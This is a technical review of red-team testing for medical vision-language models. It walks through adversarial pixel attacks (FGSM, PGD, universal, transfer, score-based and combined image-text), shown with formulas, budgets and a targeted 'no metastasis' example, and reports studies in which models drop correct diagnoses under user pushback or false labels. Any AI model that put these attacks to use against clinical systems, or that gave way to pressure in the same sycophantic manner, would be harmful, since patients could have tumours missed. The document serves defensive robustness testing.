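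The position of the altered reasoning mattered more for LLaVA-Med than for MedGemma. LLaVA-Med adopted its conclusion 33% of the time when the researchers presented it as outside evidence, and 74% of the time when they inserted it as though the model had just written it. MedGemma's rate rose only from 56% to 62%. A product that has its model continue from a saved draft could therefore be more likely to repeat an old error than one that presents the draft as a document.

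Swapping left and right had little effect. When the swapped side was presented as evidence, the answer changed as intended in 3% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 26% for MedGemma. This could be resistance to a false claim, but the models may also represent left and right poorly, in which case a correct note about the side would not help them either. Testers should report errors about sides separately, since they can lead to surgery on the wrong side.

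*GradeTrap* (2026) uses a similar design for marks inside images, attributing the same wrong answer to a peer, a teacher or an official answer key. Although the study is not medical, a tester could adapt it by marking the same wrong answer with a trainee's initials in one image and a senior pathologist's in another.

#### When the user objects

Users can also challenge an answer after the model gives it. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user insist on the opposite answer for up to ten turns. Four small open models abandoned 80% of their correct answers overall, with rates ranging from 54% for Qwen3-VL-8B to nearly 100% for MedGemma-4B. Most changes came at the first objection.

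Attaching a fabricated prescription that supported the user had opposite effects on different models. With one script, it raised the share of answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned from 46% to 90%. With another, it lowered the share for Qwen3-VL-8B from 78% to 51%. Without the prescription, telling Qwen3-VL-8B in its standing instructions that all documents were synthetic and no real patient was involved also lowered the share, from 78% to 47%. Testers should therefore not tell the model that it is being tested.

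A model may change its answer just because someone questions it, so a test also needs a challenge that suggests no alternative. *Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested a frontier VLM, not named in the methods, on 60 image questions from the Italian medical licensing exam. The model changed 94% of its answers when told that three specialists preferred another option, always to the suggested option, and 63% when merely asked to reconsider. A second frontier model, tested on a subset of 38 questions, changed only 34% of its answers after the same claim about specialists, so susceptibility to this pressure can vary greatly between models.

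Asking the model again, as a doctor naturally might to check a doubtful answer, did not reveal whether it had used the image. When a blank picture replaced the scan, the specialists' claim overturned 98% of answers and the request to reconsider overturned 52%. Neither rate was clearly different from the rate with the real image. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) likewise found that a patient who only disagreed changed the leading diagnosis more often than most patients who proposed a different diagnosis.

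### When the anatomy is unusual

A model can also misread an image by defaulting to what is more common. A natural adversarial image is an unaltered picture that people read easily but models often get wrong. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 VLMs with simple questions about what was visible in 100 images of rare anatomy, such as extra fingers or fused kidneys, and 100 matched images of typical anatomy. The models averaged 71% accuracy on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy, while three medical students averaged 91% and 83%.

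To test whether expectation explained the errors, the team measured how often models shown images of rare anatomy gave the answer that would be right for typical anatomy. This bias rate was 49% for GPT-5, 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a patient had one fused kidney, the models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases. Reversing the expectation in the wording also reversed the gap between typical and rare anatomy, which is good evidence that expectation contributes to the errors.

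High accuracy on typical anatomy did not carry over to rare anatomy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score on typical anatomy, 90%, but scored only 25% on rare anatomy. Larger models did only slightly better. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3-VL model, accuracy rose from 71% to 78% on typical anatomy and from 25% to 26% on rare anatomy. Telling the models that the anatomy might be unusual raised accuracy on rare images by 4 to 14 points for most models tested this way, but it remained far below accuracy on typical images. When the models could answer "Unsure", they did so on only 2.5% of the rare images.

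None of this measures missed tumours, but a similar problem could arise in oncology when earlier surgery has changed a patient's anatomy. A tester could include patients who have had a kidney or part of the liver removed, and ask the model to describe the anatomy before it looks for cancer.

The opposite test is to remove a finding and see whether the model still reports it. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026), researchers erased lesions from colonoscopy, X-ray, ultrasound, MRI and CT images and asked nine VLMs about the named finding. Editing can leave traces, so the study also used unedited pairs of colonoscopy images from the same patient, one with the finding and one without. Hospitals can build similar pairs from scans taken before and after treatment.

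### When should a model trust a label?

Pathologists' notes are usually right, so a model that follows them will often be right too. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, a label is correct with probability q, the model's own reading of the tissue is correct with probability p, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the probability that the label is correct is

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

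If labels are right 95% of the time and the model 60%, the label is right in 93% of disagreements. This falls to 50% only when the model is as accurate as the label. Even the invented watermarks gave some information about the diagnosis, since most slides from an ovarian cancer centre would probably show ovarian cancer. Claude 3 Opus recognised only 2% of the ovarian cancers without a watermark, so its own reading of the images was unreliable.

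The right behaviour also depends on what the hospital wants from the model. Wang and colleagues point out that an annotation can be useful in an assisted workflow but invalid in a test of unaided image reading. A model that writes up a case should pass on the pathologist's note, but one that checks the pathologist's work should not copy it, because a second reading could help only on the few slides where the note is wrong. A correct note may also describe a different piece of tissue or an earlier stage of the disease.

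When a slide's label conflicts with the tissue, a good model would describe the tissue, report the label separately, point out the conflict and leave the decision to a pathologist. The models in the pen-mark study rarely did this. Clusmann and colleagues asked them to flag suspicious or conflicting cases, but they flagged slides with false labels significantly more often than unlabelled slides only in the thyroid task.

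A warning is not enough if the model still gives the wrong answer. In 915 conversations in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, models rejected the fabricated prescription and gave the correct answer, but they later switched to the wrong answer in 40% of those conversations. When Felizzi and colleagues used blank pictures, their main model flagged the missing image on 35 of 60 questions but still answered 29 of those 35 confidently.

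A tester should therefore record the warning and the final diagnosis separately, and count warnings on slides with correct labels or no labels as false alarms. The test set should also include correctly labeled slides where the tissue alone isn't enough for a diagnosis, because a model that ignored every label would pass the false-label test but couldn't reliably diagnose these cases.

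## Testing for pixel changes too small to see

An adversarial perturbation has to be calculated, usually from the parameters of the target model or a similar one, whereas anyone with an image editor can plant words in a scan. For the tumour-board assistant, a tester could shift each pixel of the liver CT by a few grey levels and check whether the summary still mentions the metastasis. The main danger is that a poorly calculated attack will leave the summary correct and make a vulnerable product appear safe.

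### How to compute a perturbation

Let x be the image, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), q the question and y the correct answer. The loss L measures how badly a model with parameters θ does. For a VLM it is normally −log P(y | x, q), which grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, q, y)

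subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i

The first condition is the perturbation budget. The second keeps every pixel value within the grey-scale range, so an attack can lighten the black pixels that show air around a patient but can't darken them.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, q, y))

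Here x′ is the altered image and ∇ₓL is the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets lighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full budget. This would be the best possible attack on a linear model.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δₜ, q, y)))

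In this formula, δₜ is the change after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value that breaks either condition back to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of 8 grey levels and steps of 2, if a pixel has already risen by 7, another step up would bring the rise to 9, and the projection reduces it to 8.

A made-up example with one pixel shows why the extra steps help. Suppose that changing the pixel by d grey levels gives a loss of d(6 − d). The loss rises at first, so FGSM with a budget of 8 moves straight to d = 8. The loss there is −16, below the starting value of 0, so the attack has made the model more confident in the correct answer. PGD with steps of 2 alternates between d = 2 and d = 4, both of which give a loss of 8.

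The loss doesn't have to involve the answer. Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, attacked only the image encoder, by making its output for the altered image as different as possible from its output for the original:

L = −(1/P) Σₚ cos(g(x + δ)ₚ, g(x)ₚ)

Here g(x)ₚ is the encoder's vector for patch p, P is the number of patches and cos is cosine similarity. The formula does not include the question, so one altered scan can be used for every question about it.

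All of these attacks are untargeted. A targeted attack minimises L(θ, x + δ, q, y*) instead, where y* is the answer the attacker wants, such as "no metastasis". The attacker can also push the encoder's vectors towards those of another picture. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) used this method to make a VLM mistake a tank for an ambulance. A tumour-board test needs targeted attacks because an untargeted one might only change "metastasis" to "primary liver cancer", a wrong answer that would still get the patient more tests.

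### Universal patterns and transfer

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern, δ, that works on many images. The attacker finds it by maximising the total loss over a collection of images x₁, x₂, …, with the same δ added to each. The attacker doesn't need the patient's scan in advance, so a compromised scanner or conversion program could add the pattern to every image it handles.

In a transfer attack, the attacker designs the image change on a surrogate, a model they can download, instead of on the target. This can work because models trained on similar images learn similar features, as Ghosh and colleagues argue, so a change that disrupts a feature in one model may disrupt it in another. The risk is greater when the product contains the surrogate. Banerjee and Saifuddin point out that developers often leave the image encoder unchanged when they train a VLM. Anyone who knows which public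 encoder a product uses can then attack that part of it with full access.

Perturbations transfer badly when they depend on the quirks of one model. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) countered this by randomly masking parts of the pattern and disrupting the attention step while they calculated the perturbation. The resulting pattern did less damage to the surrogate, the model used to calculate it, but more to other models. Larger steps kept increasing the damage to the surrogate, while the damage to other models peaked at a medium step size. A tester who chooses the settings that damage the surrogate most may therefore produce an attack that transfers poorly.

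There is also a level of access between seeing the parameters and seeing only the written reply. Some services return a probability for the next token, and an attacker can use it to estimate the gradient. One common way is to add a small random pattern u to the image, then subtract it, and compare the losses:

slope along u ≈ [L(x + cu) − L(x − cu)] / 2c

where c is a small number. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* reports that an attack using these scores changed more than 40% of initially correct multiple-choice answers. The models were MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B and Qwen3-VL 4B. Testers should ask whether the product's interface exposes such scores, including to other software in the hospital.

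### What the budget means on a CT

A budget in grey levels means little to a radiologist, so it helps to convert it to Hounsfield units. If the software displays a window W Hounsfield units wide on 255 grey levels, and ε is the budget as a fraction of that range, the largest change in density is ε × W.

| Display window | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 units (narrow, for the liver) | 2.5 units | 5 units | 10 units |
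| 400 units (soft tissue) | 6.3 units | 12.5 units | 25 units |
| 1,500 units (lung) | 24 units | 47 units | 94 units |

The visibility of a 12.5-unit change depends on its pattern. Noise in an abdominal CT often has a standard deviation of 10 units or more, so fine speckle of 12.5 units could pass for ordinary noise. At 25 units, the speckle would probably make the image look noisier than usual. Narrowing the window also makes the change more obvious, since 12.5 units is 8 grey levels in a 400-unit window but 20 in a 160-unit window. There appears to be no published study of whether radiologists notice perturbations of these sizes on CT.

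These budgets can also be large enough to remove a faint tumour. If a liver lesion is 20 units darker than its surroundings, an attack with a budget of 12.5 units could lighten the lesion by 10 and darken the surrounding tissue by 10, leaving no difference between them. A radiologist would then miss the tumour too, and "no lesion" would be a fair description of the altered image. Testers should compare the average density of the lesion and its surroundings before and after the attack. If the difference has shrunk a lot, the test does not show that the model misreads something a doctor can see.

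Changes within the same budget can be easier to see on some images than on others. Wang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 20 grey levels and describe the altered bowel-tissue images as almost indistinguishable from the originals. They report that the same pattern caused clear visual changes on images from another collection. It is safer to have clinicians compare a sample of altered and unaltered images without knowing which is which, using the zoom and contrast controls in their usual viewer.

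For CT scans and X-rays, the tester also has to keep each pixel's red, green and blue values equal, because the images are greyscale. Most image encoders expect all three values, and attack software may change them independently, producing coloured speckle that a greyscale file can't store. Keeping the values equal limits the changes an attack can make. The study of attacks using token scores found them consistently more effective when they could change colour as well as brightness.

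### Export, resizing and compression

A perturbation must still be present when the image reaches the model. Saving a CT in whole Hounsfield units removes little of it, because rounding changes each pixel by at most half a unit, or about a third of a grey level in a 400-unit window. A wider display window than the attacker assumed weakens it much more. If the attacker assumes a 400-unit window and the product uses a 2,000-unit one, a change of 8 grey levels shrinks to 1.6.

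Resizing can have a similar effect. When software reduces an X-ray from 3,000 pixels wide to 336 by averaging, each new pixel combines about 80 old ones. If the changes to those 80 are random and unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and a change of 8 grey levels typically shrinks to less than 1. But an attacker who knows the final size can shift all 80 in the same direction, and nearly the full change survives.

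JPEG compression discards fine detail first, so it should weaken pixel-by-pixel speckle more than smooth patterns. The same is true of blurring. When Wang and colleagues blurred the attacked images, most of the lost accuracy returned. They then included the blurring in the attack calculation, and accuracy fell again in all seven models they tested. An attacker can do this with any processing step they can imitate, by maximising

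average over T of L(θ, T(x + δ), q, y)

where T stands for the possible ways of resizing, compressing or windowing the image. A fair test includes the product's own processing in the same way.

There is little published evidence on how a hospital's DICOM export affects such changes, but a tester can measure this by sending the original and altered files through the whole product, saving the two images that reach the model and calculating the average difference between them. If only a fraction of a grey level remains, the tester can learn something about this attack and this processing chain from an unchanged answer, but almost nothing about the model.

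### Results on medical VLMs

Shiroshima and Takemoto tested 18 images of confirmed cancers, three from each of six imaging types. They attacked MedGemma with full access to its parameters. For the transfer attacks, they used OpenCLIP, BiomedCLIP and BLIP, three other public image-text models, as surrogates. They also tested planted instructions in the typed prompt and in the image. The table gives attack success rates.

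| Model | Planted instructions | Pixel changes, by transfer | Pixel changes, full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 38% | 37% | Over 80% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 6% | Not possible |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% | Not possible |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69% | 17% | Not possible |

Which models are most vulnerable depends on the kind of attack. Claude 4.1 Opus was the most vulnerable to planted instructions but resisted most pixel changes. MedGemma was the least vulnerable to planted instructions but the second most vulnerable to pixel changes. A hospital that has run only one of these tests can't assume the other would give the same result.

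The study is a short conference abstract that gives no budget, number of steps or definition of success. A rate of 37% isn't a whole number of cases out of 18, so the figures probably pool several answers or attacks per case. With so few patients, the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet is probably real, but the one between GPT-5 and MedGemma could easily be due to chance. Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training made MedGemma more resistant to planted instructions, but this is hard to judge from one medical model that also differs from the others in size and in how well it reads text.

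Banerjee and Saifuddin used a much larger sample of almost 35,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. With full access to the models, a budget of 4/255 and ten steps, they cut the accuracy of MedGemma-1 27B from 86% to 74% and that of the general-purpose Gemma-4 26B from 76% to 17%. The second score is worse than guessing among four options, so it would be worth checking whether some replies were no longer usable answers.

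The attack also lowered MedGemma's score more on questions about where something was (14 points) than on questions about whether it was there (11 points). In one example, the model placed a shadow at the base of the right lung instead of the left, while still identifying a catheter correctly. Gemma-4 did not show this difference on the X-rays, but testers should still score location separately, because a report that puts a real tumour on the wrong side may look convincing.

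MedGemma's loss of 12 points seems small compared with the success rate of over 80% in the smaller study. The two studies may have used different model versions and measures, but the difference in attacks probably matters too. Banerjee and Saifuddin only disrupted the encoder's output, whereas an attack on the answer can search for changes that affect one diagnosis. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) found that PGD lowered the smaller MedGemma-4B's score from 69% to 54%, while models fine-tuned in the ordinary way did well on clean images but fell to about 25% under attack. A hospital or vendor that fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat the test afterwards.

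None of these studies tested medical images on the successors to GPT-5 or Claude 4.1 Opus.

### Pathology

Thota, Veerla and colleagues (2024) began the work on pathology with *Demonstration of an Adversarial Attack Against a Multimodal Vision Language Model*. They attacked PLIP, a contrastive model trained on pathology pictures and captions, many of them from Twitter. They ran a targeted PGD attack on 7,180 small images of bowel tissue from 50 patients to make PLIP choose a particular wrong tissue type. The attack succeeded on every tissue type within ten steps.

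The paper gives ε as 0.3 without stating the scale, so the size of the changes is unclear. If this meant 0.3 of the full grey scale, pixels could change by up to 76 levels, which should be easy to see. But the example images score 0.94 to 0.99 on structural similarity, where 1 means identical, so the real changes were probably much smaller. The experiment shows that an attacker with full access can control PLIP's answer, but its ε can't be compared with those of later studies.

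Wang and colleagues tested whether one pattern of pixel changes could reduce the accuracy of many models. They computed the pattern on UNI2-h, a pathology image encoder, using 900 images and about 13 minutes of computing. A simple classifier then used each encoder's output to distinguish nine tissue types. When added to new images, the pattern cut accuracy with UNI2-h from 97% to 12%, about as good as guessing. Among the encoders not used to compute the pattern, accuracy fell from 97% to 26% with Virchow2 and from 96% to 49% with Prov-GigaPath.

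They also compared this universal pattern with more specialised ones on UNI2-h. Patterns made for individual images reduced accuracy on those images to zero but left it at 95% on others. A pattern made for one tissue type cut accuracy on new images of that type to 30%. An attacker can therefore do the most damage with access to the patient's slide, but can still do a great deal without having seen it.

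Wang and colleagues think the pattern transfers so well because it contains small dark spots that resemble cell nuclei. Every pathology model has to rely on nuclei, so false ones disrupt them all. Many of the encoders also cut images into patches of the same size, and the pattern lines up with the patch edges, which may also help it transfer. This alignment can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also lowered the accuracy of two models that don't divide images into such patches. On one dataset, KimiaNet's accuracy fell from 93% to 47% and CSCO's from 83% to 20%.

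The effect on models that use text was smaller. When the contrastive model CONCH matched images to written descriptions, the pattern from UNI2-h lowered its accuracy from 79% to 70%. The team then computed a new pattern on CONCH and used it against SlideChat, a VLM that answers questions about whole slides and uses CONCH as its image encoder. SlideChat's overall accuracy fell only from 54% to 49%, though it was already low. An average over all questions can hide a serious loss on one that affects treatment, such as oestrogen receptor status, which helps determine whether a breast cancer patient receives hormone treatment. SlideChat's accuracy on that question fell from 79% to 61%.

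### How a weak attack makes a model look safe

The choice between FGSM and PGD can reverse a test's conclusion. In *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers that label chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, including an ensemble that used both the X-ray and its report. The ensemble's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92 without an attack. At a budget of 8/255, it fell to 84 under FGSM and 15 under ten steps of PGD. A tester who used only FGSM would have called the ensemble fairly robust. In the pathology study, UNI2-h's accuracy was 67% under FGSM and 12% under the stronger attack.

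This has probably affected published ratings. The benchmark *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) used FGSM and found little effect at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels. It rated PLIP among the more robust models, even at larger budgets, but Thota and colleagues fooled PLIP every time with PGD. The two tests used different budgets and aims, so they don't contradict each other, but a buyer who read only the benchmark would have got the wrong impression of PLIP's robustness.

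Transfer attacks vary even more. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several on recent commercial models. Each attack was meant to make a model describe one everyday picture as if it were another. The main test used 100 pairs of pictures and a budget of 16/255, and a language model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

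| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (2023), best of three surrogates | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| SGHA-Attack (2026) | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| SSA-CWA (2023) | 11% | 12% | 17% |
| M-Attack, the team's earlier method | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| M-Attack-V2, the new method | 60% | 61% | 97% |
| M-Attack-V2 with two more surrogates | 73% | 75% | 99% |

Someone who tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 with only the first attack would have found it almost immune. The second attack is recent but did no better, so a new method isn't necessarily strong. Claude 4 Sonnet's 6% rate in the medical study may likewise reflect the attack's weakness more than the model's robustness. These results show that recent closed models remain vulnerable to transfer attacks, and that the changes survive whatever processing these services apply. Reasoning also offered little protection. OpenAI's o3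 sometimes noticed odd visual artefacts, but the attack still succeeded 98% of the time. These results don't measure how often an attack would cause a missed tumour, since hiding a lesion is a different task from turning one everyday object into another.

Poorly chosen test questions can also hide a vulnerability. On MedXpertQA, a set of medical exam questions with long written case descriptions, the attack by Banerjee and Saifuddin lowered MedGemma-1 27B's accuracy only from 27% to 25%. The models did almost as well on these questions without any image, so damaging the image could make little difference. Yet the attack based on token scores changed over 40% of correct answers on the same benchmark. Both results are possible because, when accuracy is close to guessing, many correct answers are lucky and easy to overturn, and other answers may become correct by chance. Testers should choose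 questions that the model can answer only with the image, and count changed answers as well as average accuracy.

Random noise can serve as a control. In a test on everyday photographs, Banerjee and Saifuddin found that random noise changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points, while PGD cut Gemma-4's accuracy on questions about how objects relate to each other from 53% to 38%. However, their noise typically changed pixels by only about half the maximum allowed, whereas attacks often change many pixels by the full amount. Shuffling the pixels of the perturbation is a fairer control because it keeps the size of every change but destroys the pattern.

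### Choosing the attack

Full access to the model gives the most informative test, because it doesn't depend on finding a good surrogate. A hospital can ask the vendor to run the test or to provide the model in a secure environment. If the vendor refuses, a transfer attack is the realistic alternative, but a failed one is weak evidence of safety. Mozhegova and colleagues found that images altered to fool one of their fusion models had almost no effect on the others at 8/255. Yet a direct attack worked on each model or, for the late-fusion model, on its image branch.

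The best surrogate is the public model behind the product. If the vendor won't name that model, the surrogates should be encoders with different patch sizes, including at least one trained on medical data. Zhao and colleagues raised their attack's success rate against GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 73% by adding two surrogates of other types.

The budget should fit the attacker's type of access. Full-access tests in pathology have used 4/255 and 8/255, as in *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (2025). Zhao and colleagues found that all the transfer attacks they tried at 4/255 were weak against the two GPT models. A transfer test should therefore go up to 16/255 and check whether clinicians can see the changes. Reporting results at several budgets is better than choosing one, and CT reports should also give each budget in Hounsfield units.

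Thota and colleagues, who had full access to the model, succeeded with ten steps, while Zhao's team normally used 300 for transfer attacks. More steps don't make up for a poor method, as M-Attack-V2 did better with 100 than its predecessor did with 500. Each altered image also needs to be tested with several differently worded questions, including some that weren't used to compute the perturbation, because an attacker rarely controls what the clinician will ask and may design the perturbation to work across different prompts, as *SPARTA* describes.

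Before concluding that a model resisted, the tester should check that the attack worked as intended.

| Check | Sign of a faulty or weak attack |
|---|---|
| Compare FGSM and PGD at the same budget | PGD does less damage |
| Multiply the step size by the number of steps | The result is smaller than the budget, so no pixel can reach the limit |
| Double the number of steps | The success rate is still rising |
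| Allow a very large, visible change with full access | The model still answers many questions correctly |
| Run a transfer attack on its own surrogate | It fails there too |
| Save the altered image as a file and load it again | The attack worked only before saving |

The fourth check needs questions that depend on the image. With a large enough budget, an attack can turn any scan into uniform grey, and a model that still gives the right diagnosis must be getting it from the text or guessing.

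## Testing attacks that use image and text together

An attack that alters both a patient's scan and the report that comes with it may succeed where either change alone would fail. In the tumour-board example, someone who handles the outside clinic's disc could add a perturbation to the liver CT and reword a sentence in the clinic's report. A tester who has already tried the two changes separately can reuse the altered files, so testing them together takes little extra work.

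### Four runs for each patient

Suppose again that the scan supports "tumour" with a strength of 3 in log-odds and the report with a strength of 2. An attack on the scan takes away 4, and a small edit to the report takes away 1.5. If the model adds up the evidence, the totals are as follows.

| | Original report | Altered report |
|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 5 | 3.5 |
| Altered scan | 1 | −0.5 |

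The model misses the tumour only when both the scan and the report are altered, so testing each change separately would not reveal the failure. The smallest adequate test therefore has four runs per patient: neither input altered, only the scan altered, only the report altered, and both altered. The run with both changes should use the same altered scan and report as the single-change runs.

Take only the patients whom the model reads correctly in the clean run, and let I, T and B be the numbers it then gets wrong in the image-only, text-only and combined runs. The number of patients whom only the combination harms is at least

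B − I − T

For example, suppose that out of 40 patients, altering the scan misleads the model on 6, altering the report misleads it on 10, and altering both misleads it on 24. The single changes can account for at most 16 of those 24, so at least 8 patients were misjudged only when both inputs were altered. A result of zero or less doesn't rule out such patients, because the same person may count in both I and T. The tester has to compare the answers patient by patient to check whether there are any.

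### Does a second input protect a classifier?

Mozhegova and colleagues tried all four combinations on three classifiers that label a pair of chest X-rays, one frontal and one lateral, as normal or abnormal. The data came from 3,999 examinations collected by Indiana University, each with a written report, and the team kept a fifth of them for testing. They attacked the images with FGSM and PGD, and attacked the text by replacing words with synonyms or deleting half the words.

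The table gives F1 scores. A budget of 0.03 is about 8/255. The fourth column shows how the late-fusion model's image or text branch performed alone under the same attack.

| Attack | Early fusion | Late fusion | Late fusion, attacked branch alone | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.94 | 93.73 | – | 91.88 |
| PGD, 0.03 | 90.54 | 92.25 | 0 | 14.65 |
| PGD, 0.2 | 18.67 | 83.51 | 0 | 3.97 |
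| Synonyms | 49.60 | 33.04 | 37.32 | 57.22 |
| Half the words deleted | 79.94 | 79.68 | 81.08 | 80.66 |
| PGD, 0.03, and synonyms | 12.54 | 31.34 | – | 0.70 |
| PGD, 0.03, and deletion | 46.56 | 48.05 | – | 9.86 |

Late fusion seems robust to pixel changes. PGD ruined its image branch, yet the whole model still scored 92.25, probably because of how the final layer weighs the two branches. That layer has only four inputs, two from each branch, and learns during training how much to rely on each. The team reports that the image classifier was poor and the text classifier strong, so training would have favoured the text.

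The results of the text attacks fit this explanation. When words were deleted or replaced with synonyms, the late-fusion model scored slightly below its text branch alone, so the intact X-rays did not protect it. Adding a PGD attack on the images to the synonym attack lowered the score by less than 2 more points, because the text already determined most of the model's answers.

The model still used the images. When half the words were missing, PGD lowered its score from 79.68 to 48.05. This is probably because deleting words leaves the text score close to zero for many patients, so even a lightly weighted image score can change the answer, whereas synonyms often push the text score firmly to the wrong side.

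Early fusion behaved most like the worked example. PGD lowered its score by 4 points and synonyms by 45, but the two together lowered it by 82, 33 more than the sum. The ensemble has no trained weighting, so a very confident wrong image score can override the text. PGD alone lowered the ensemble's score so much that adding synonyms made little difference. Small differences in these results may not mean much. For example, late fusion scored 42.78 against synonyms combined with the weaker FGSM attack, which is better than its score against synonyms alone.

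Mozhegova and colleagues conclude that combining inputs makes a model more robust. Their results support this for small pixel changes in two of the three designs, but not for changes to the text. Even the support for pixel changes is weaker than it looks, because the model could rely on text that contained the radiologist's findings and impression. An impression such as "No acute pulmonary disease" almost states the answer, and a product that drafts the report would not have this text. A fairer test would give the model only the reason for the scan, such as chest pain.

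The text attack is just as hard to apply to a hospital. The software took synonyms from a dictionary regardless of context. One altered report described a "cold-shoulder megacardia", apparently from "slight cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), and another described the spaces around the lungs as "unmortgaged", probably from "clear". Anyone reading these reports would notice the errors. The low scores therefore show how the classifiers handle nonsense, and a fluent false sentence could lower the scores by a larger or smaller amount.

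Work outside medicine also suggests that extra inputs do not by themselves protect a model. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested models with three inputs, such as video frames, motion and sound. An attack on one input could outweigh the two clean inputs. Under such an attack, a three-input model did not always do better than a model that used only the attacked input.

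They then trained a small extra network to identify which input disagreed with the others, so that the model could leave it out. Compared with earlier defences, this improved results under attack by 7.8–25.2% for recognising actions and 19.7–48.2% for detecting objects, but only by 1.6–6.7% for judging sentiment, the one task that included text. The method relies on a majority of the inputs agreeing, so if a model has only a scan and a report, a disagreement doesn't reveal which one is false. The method also wouldn't help if an attacker made both inputs support the same wrong answer.

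### Fitting the image change to the text change

Testing an image change and a text change that were made separately may understate the danger, even when they are combined, because an attacker can design one to fit the other. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) proposed an early method that attacks both inputs together, and found that it worked better across several models and tasks. *VLATTACK* (2023) argues that changing only one input often fails because the link between image and text survives. Its method prepares a ranked list of altered texts, then continues the image attack with each of them in place. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time, in which the attack became weaker without its text part, its image part or the step that optimises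 them together. None of these studies is medical.

A tester with full access can do a simple version of this. They write a plausible false report first, then compute the perturbation with that report in the prompt:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, q′, y)

Here q′ is the question together with the altered report, and the other symbols are the same as for PGD. The resulting scan goes into both the image-only and the combined run. Because it was computed with the altered report, it may be a weak attack when paired with the original report. The image-only run therefore also needs a scan computed with the original report, or the combination could look more dangerous than it is.

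### MedFocusLeak changes only the image

Ghosh and colleagues describe their transfer attack, MedFocusLeak, as multimodal. GPT-4 first rewrites the findings into a plausible wrong diagnosis for the same type of image. The software writes this text on a blank picture, then adjusts the pixels and the wording in turn to make a combined target. A segmentation model outlines the part of the scan that matters for the diagnosis. The attack alters only patches outside that outline, by up to 16/255, so that public CLIP encoders give the scan vectors similar to the target's.

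A further term in the loss draws attention away from the lesion:

log A(lesion) − log A

where A is the total attention that an area of the scan receives. If the lesion receives 80% and the background 20%, the value is 1.39. If the attack shifts this to 30% and 70%, it falls to −0.85.

Leaving the lesion untouched makes a missed tumour easier to interpret, because the attack can't have erased it. But this depends on the lesion's outline, since a second metastasis or an enlarged lymph node outside it would count as background and could be altered. Ghosh and colleagues expect the attack to work less well on pathology slides, where tissue may leave little background to alter.

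In the MedFocusLeak tests, the models appear to have received an altered scan and an unaltered question, despite the word "multimodal". The evaluation protocol specifies the same prompt for the clean and attacked scans, and the formal definition uses "adversarial text" to mean the model's output. The threat model and the conclusion mention altering the prompt as well as the scan, but the protocol is the best guide to what the team did, so MedFocusLeak belongs in the image-only run. Its results do not show what happens when someone also edits the report.

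In the ablations, "image only" and "text only" therefore describe how the team built the attack, not which input they altered. The table gives misdirection scores from 0 to 1.

| How the attack was built | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Text only | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Both, without drawing attention away | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

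The text part of the attack contributed more than the image part, and using both added almost nothing against MedVLM-R1, a medical model. Drawing attention away helped the attack against all three models. The attack also relied heavily on one public encoder, the largest CLIP model. Without it, the score for Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 0.04.

The scores may overstate how well the attacks work. GPT-4 assigned them by comparing each model's answer to the altered scan with its answer to the original, not with the correct diagnosis, so an attack that happened to correct a mistake could count as a success. Answers also vary by chance, and the study doesn't report how two answers to the same unaltered scan would score. At a budget of only 4/255, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.33, higher than its score under the image-only version at 16/255, so ordinary variation may account for part of the score.

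GPT-5's scores ranged from 0.46 for chest X-rays to 0.51 for skin images. This range excludes ultrasound, because the paper labels those GPT-5 results "predicted". Under the judge's instructions, scores of 0.4 to 0.6 count as partial or ambiguous. It isn't clear whether the published figures are average scores or the share of attacks that scored above some cut-off.

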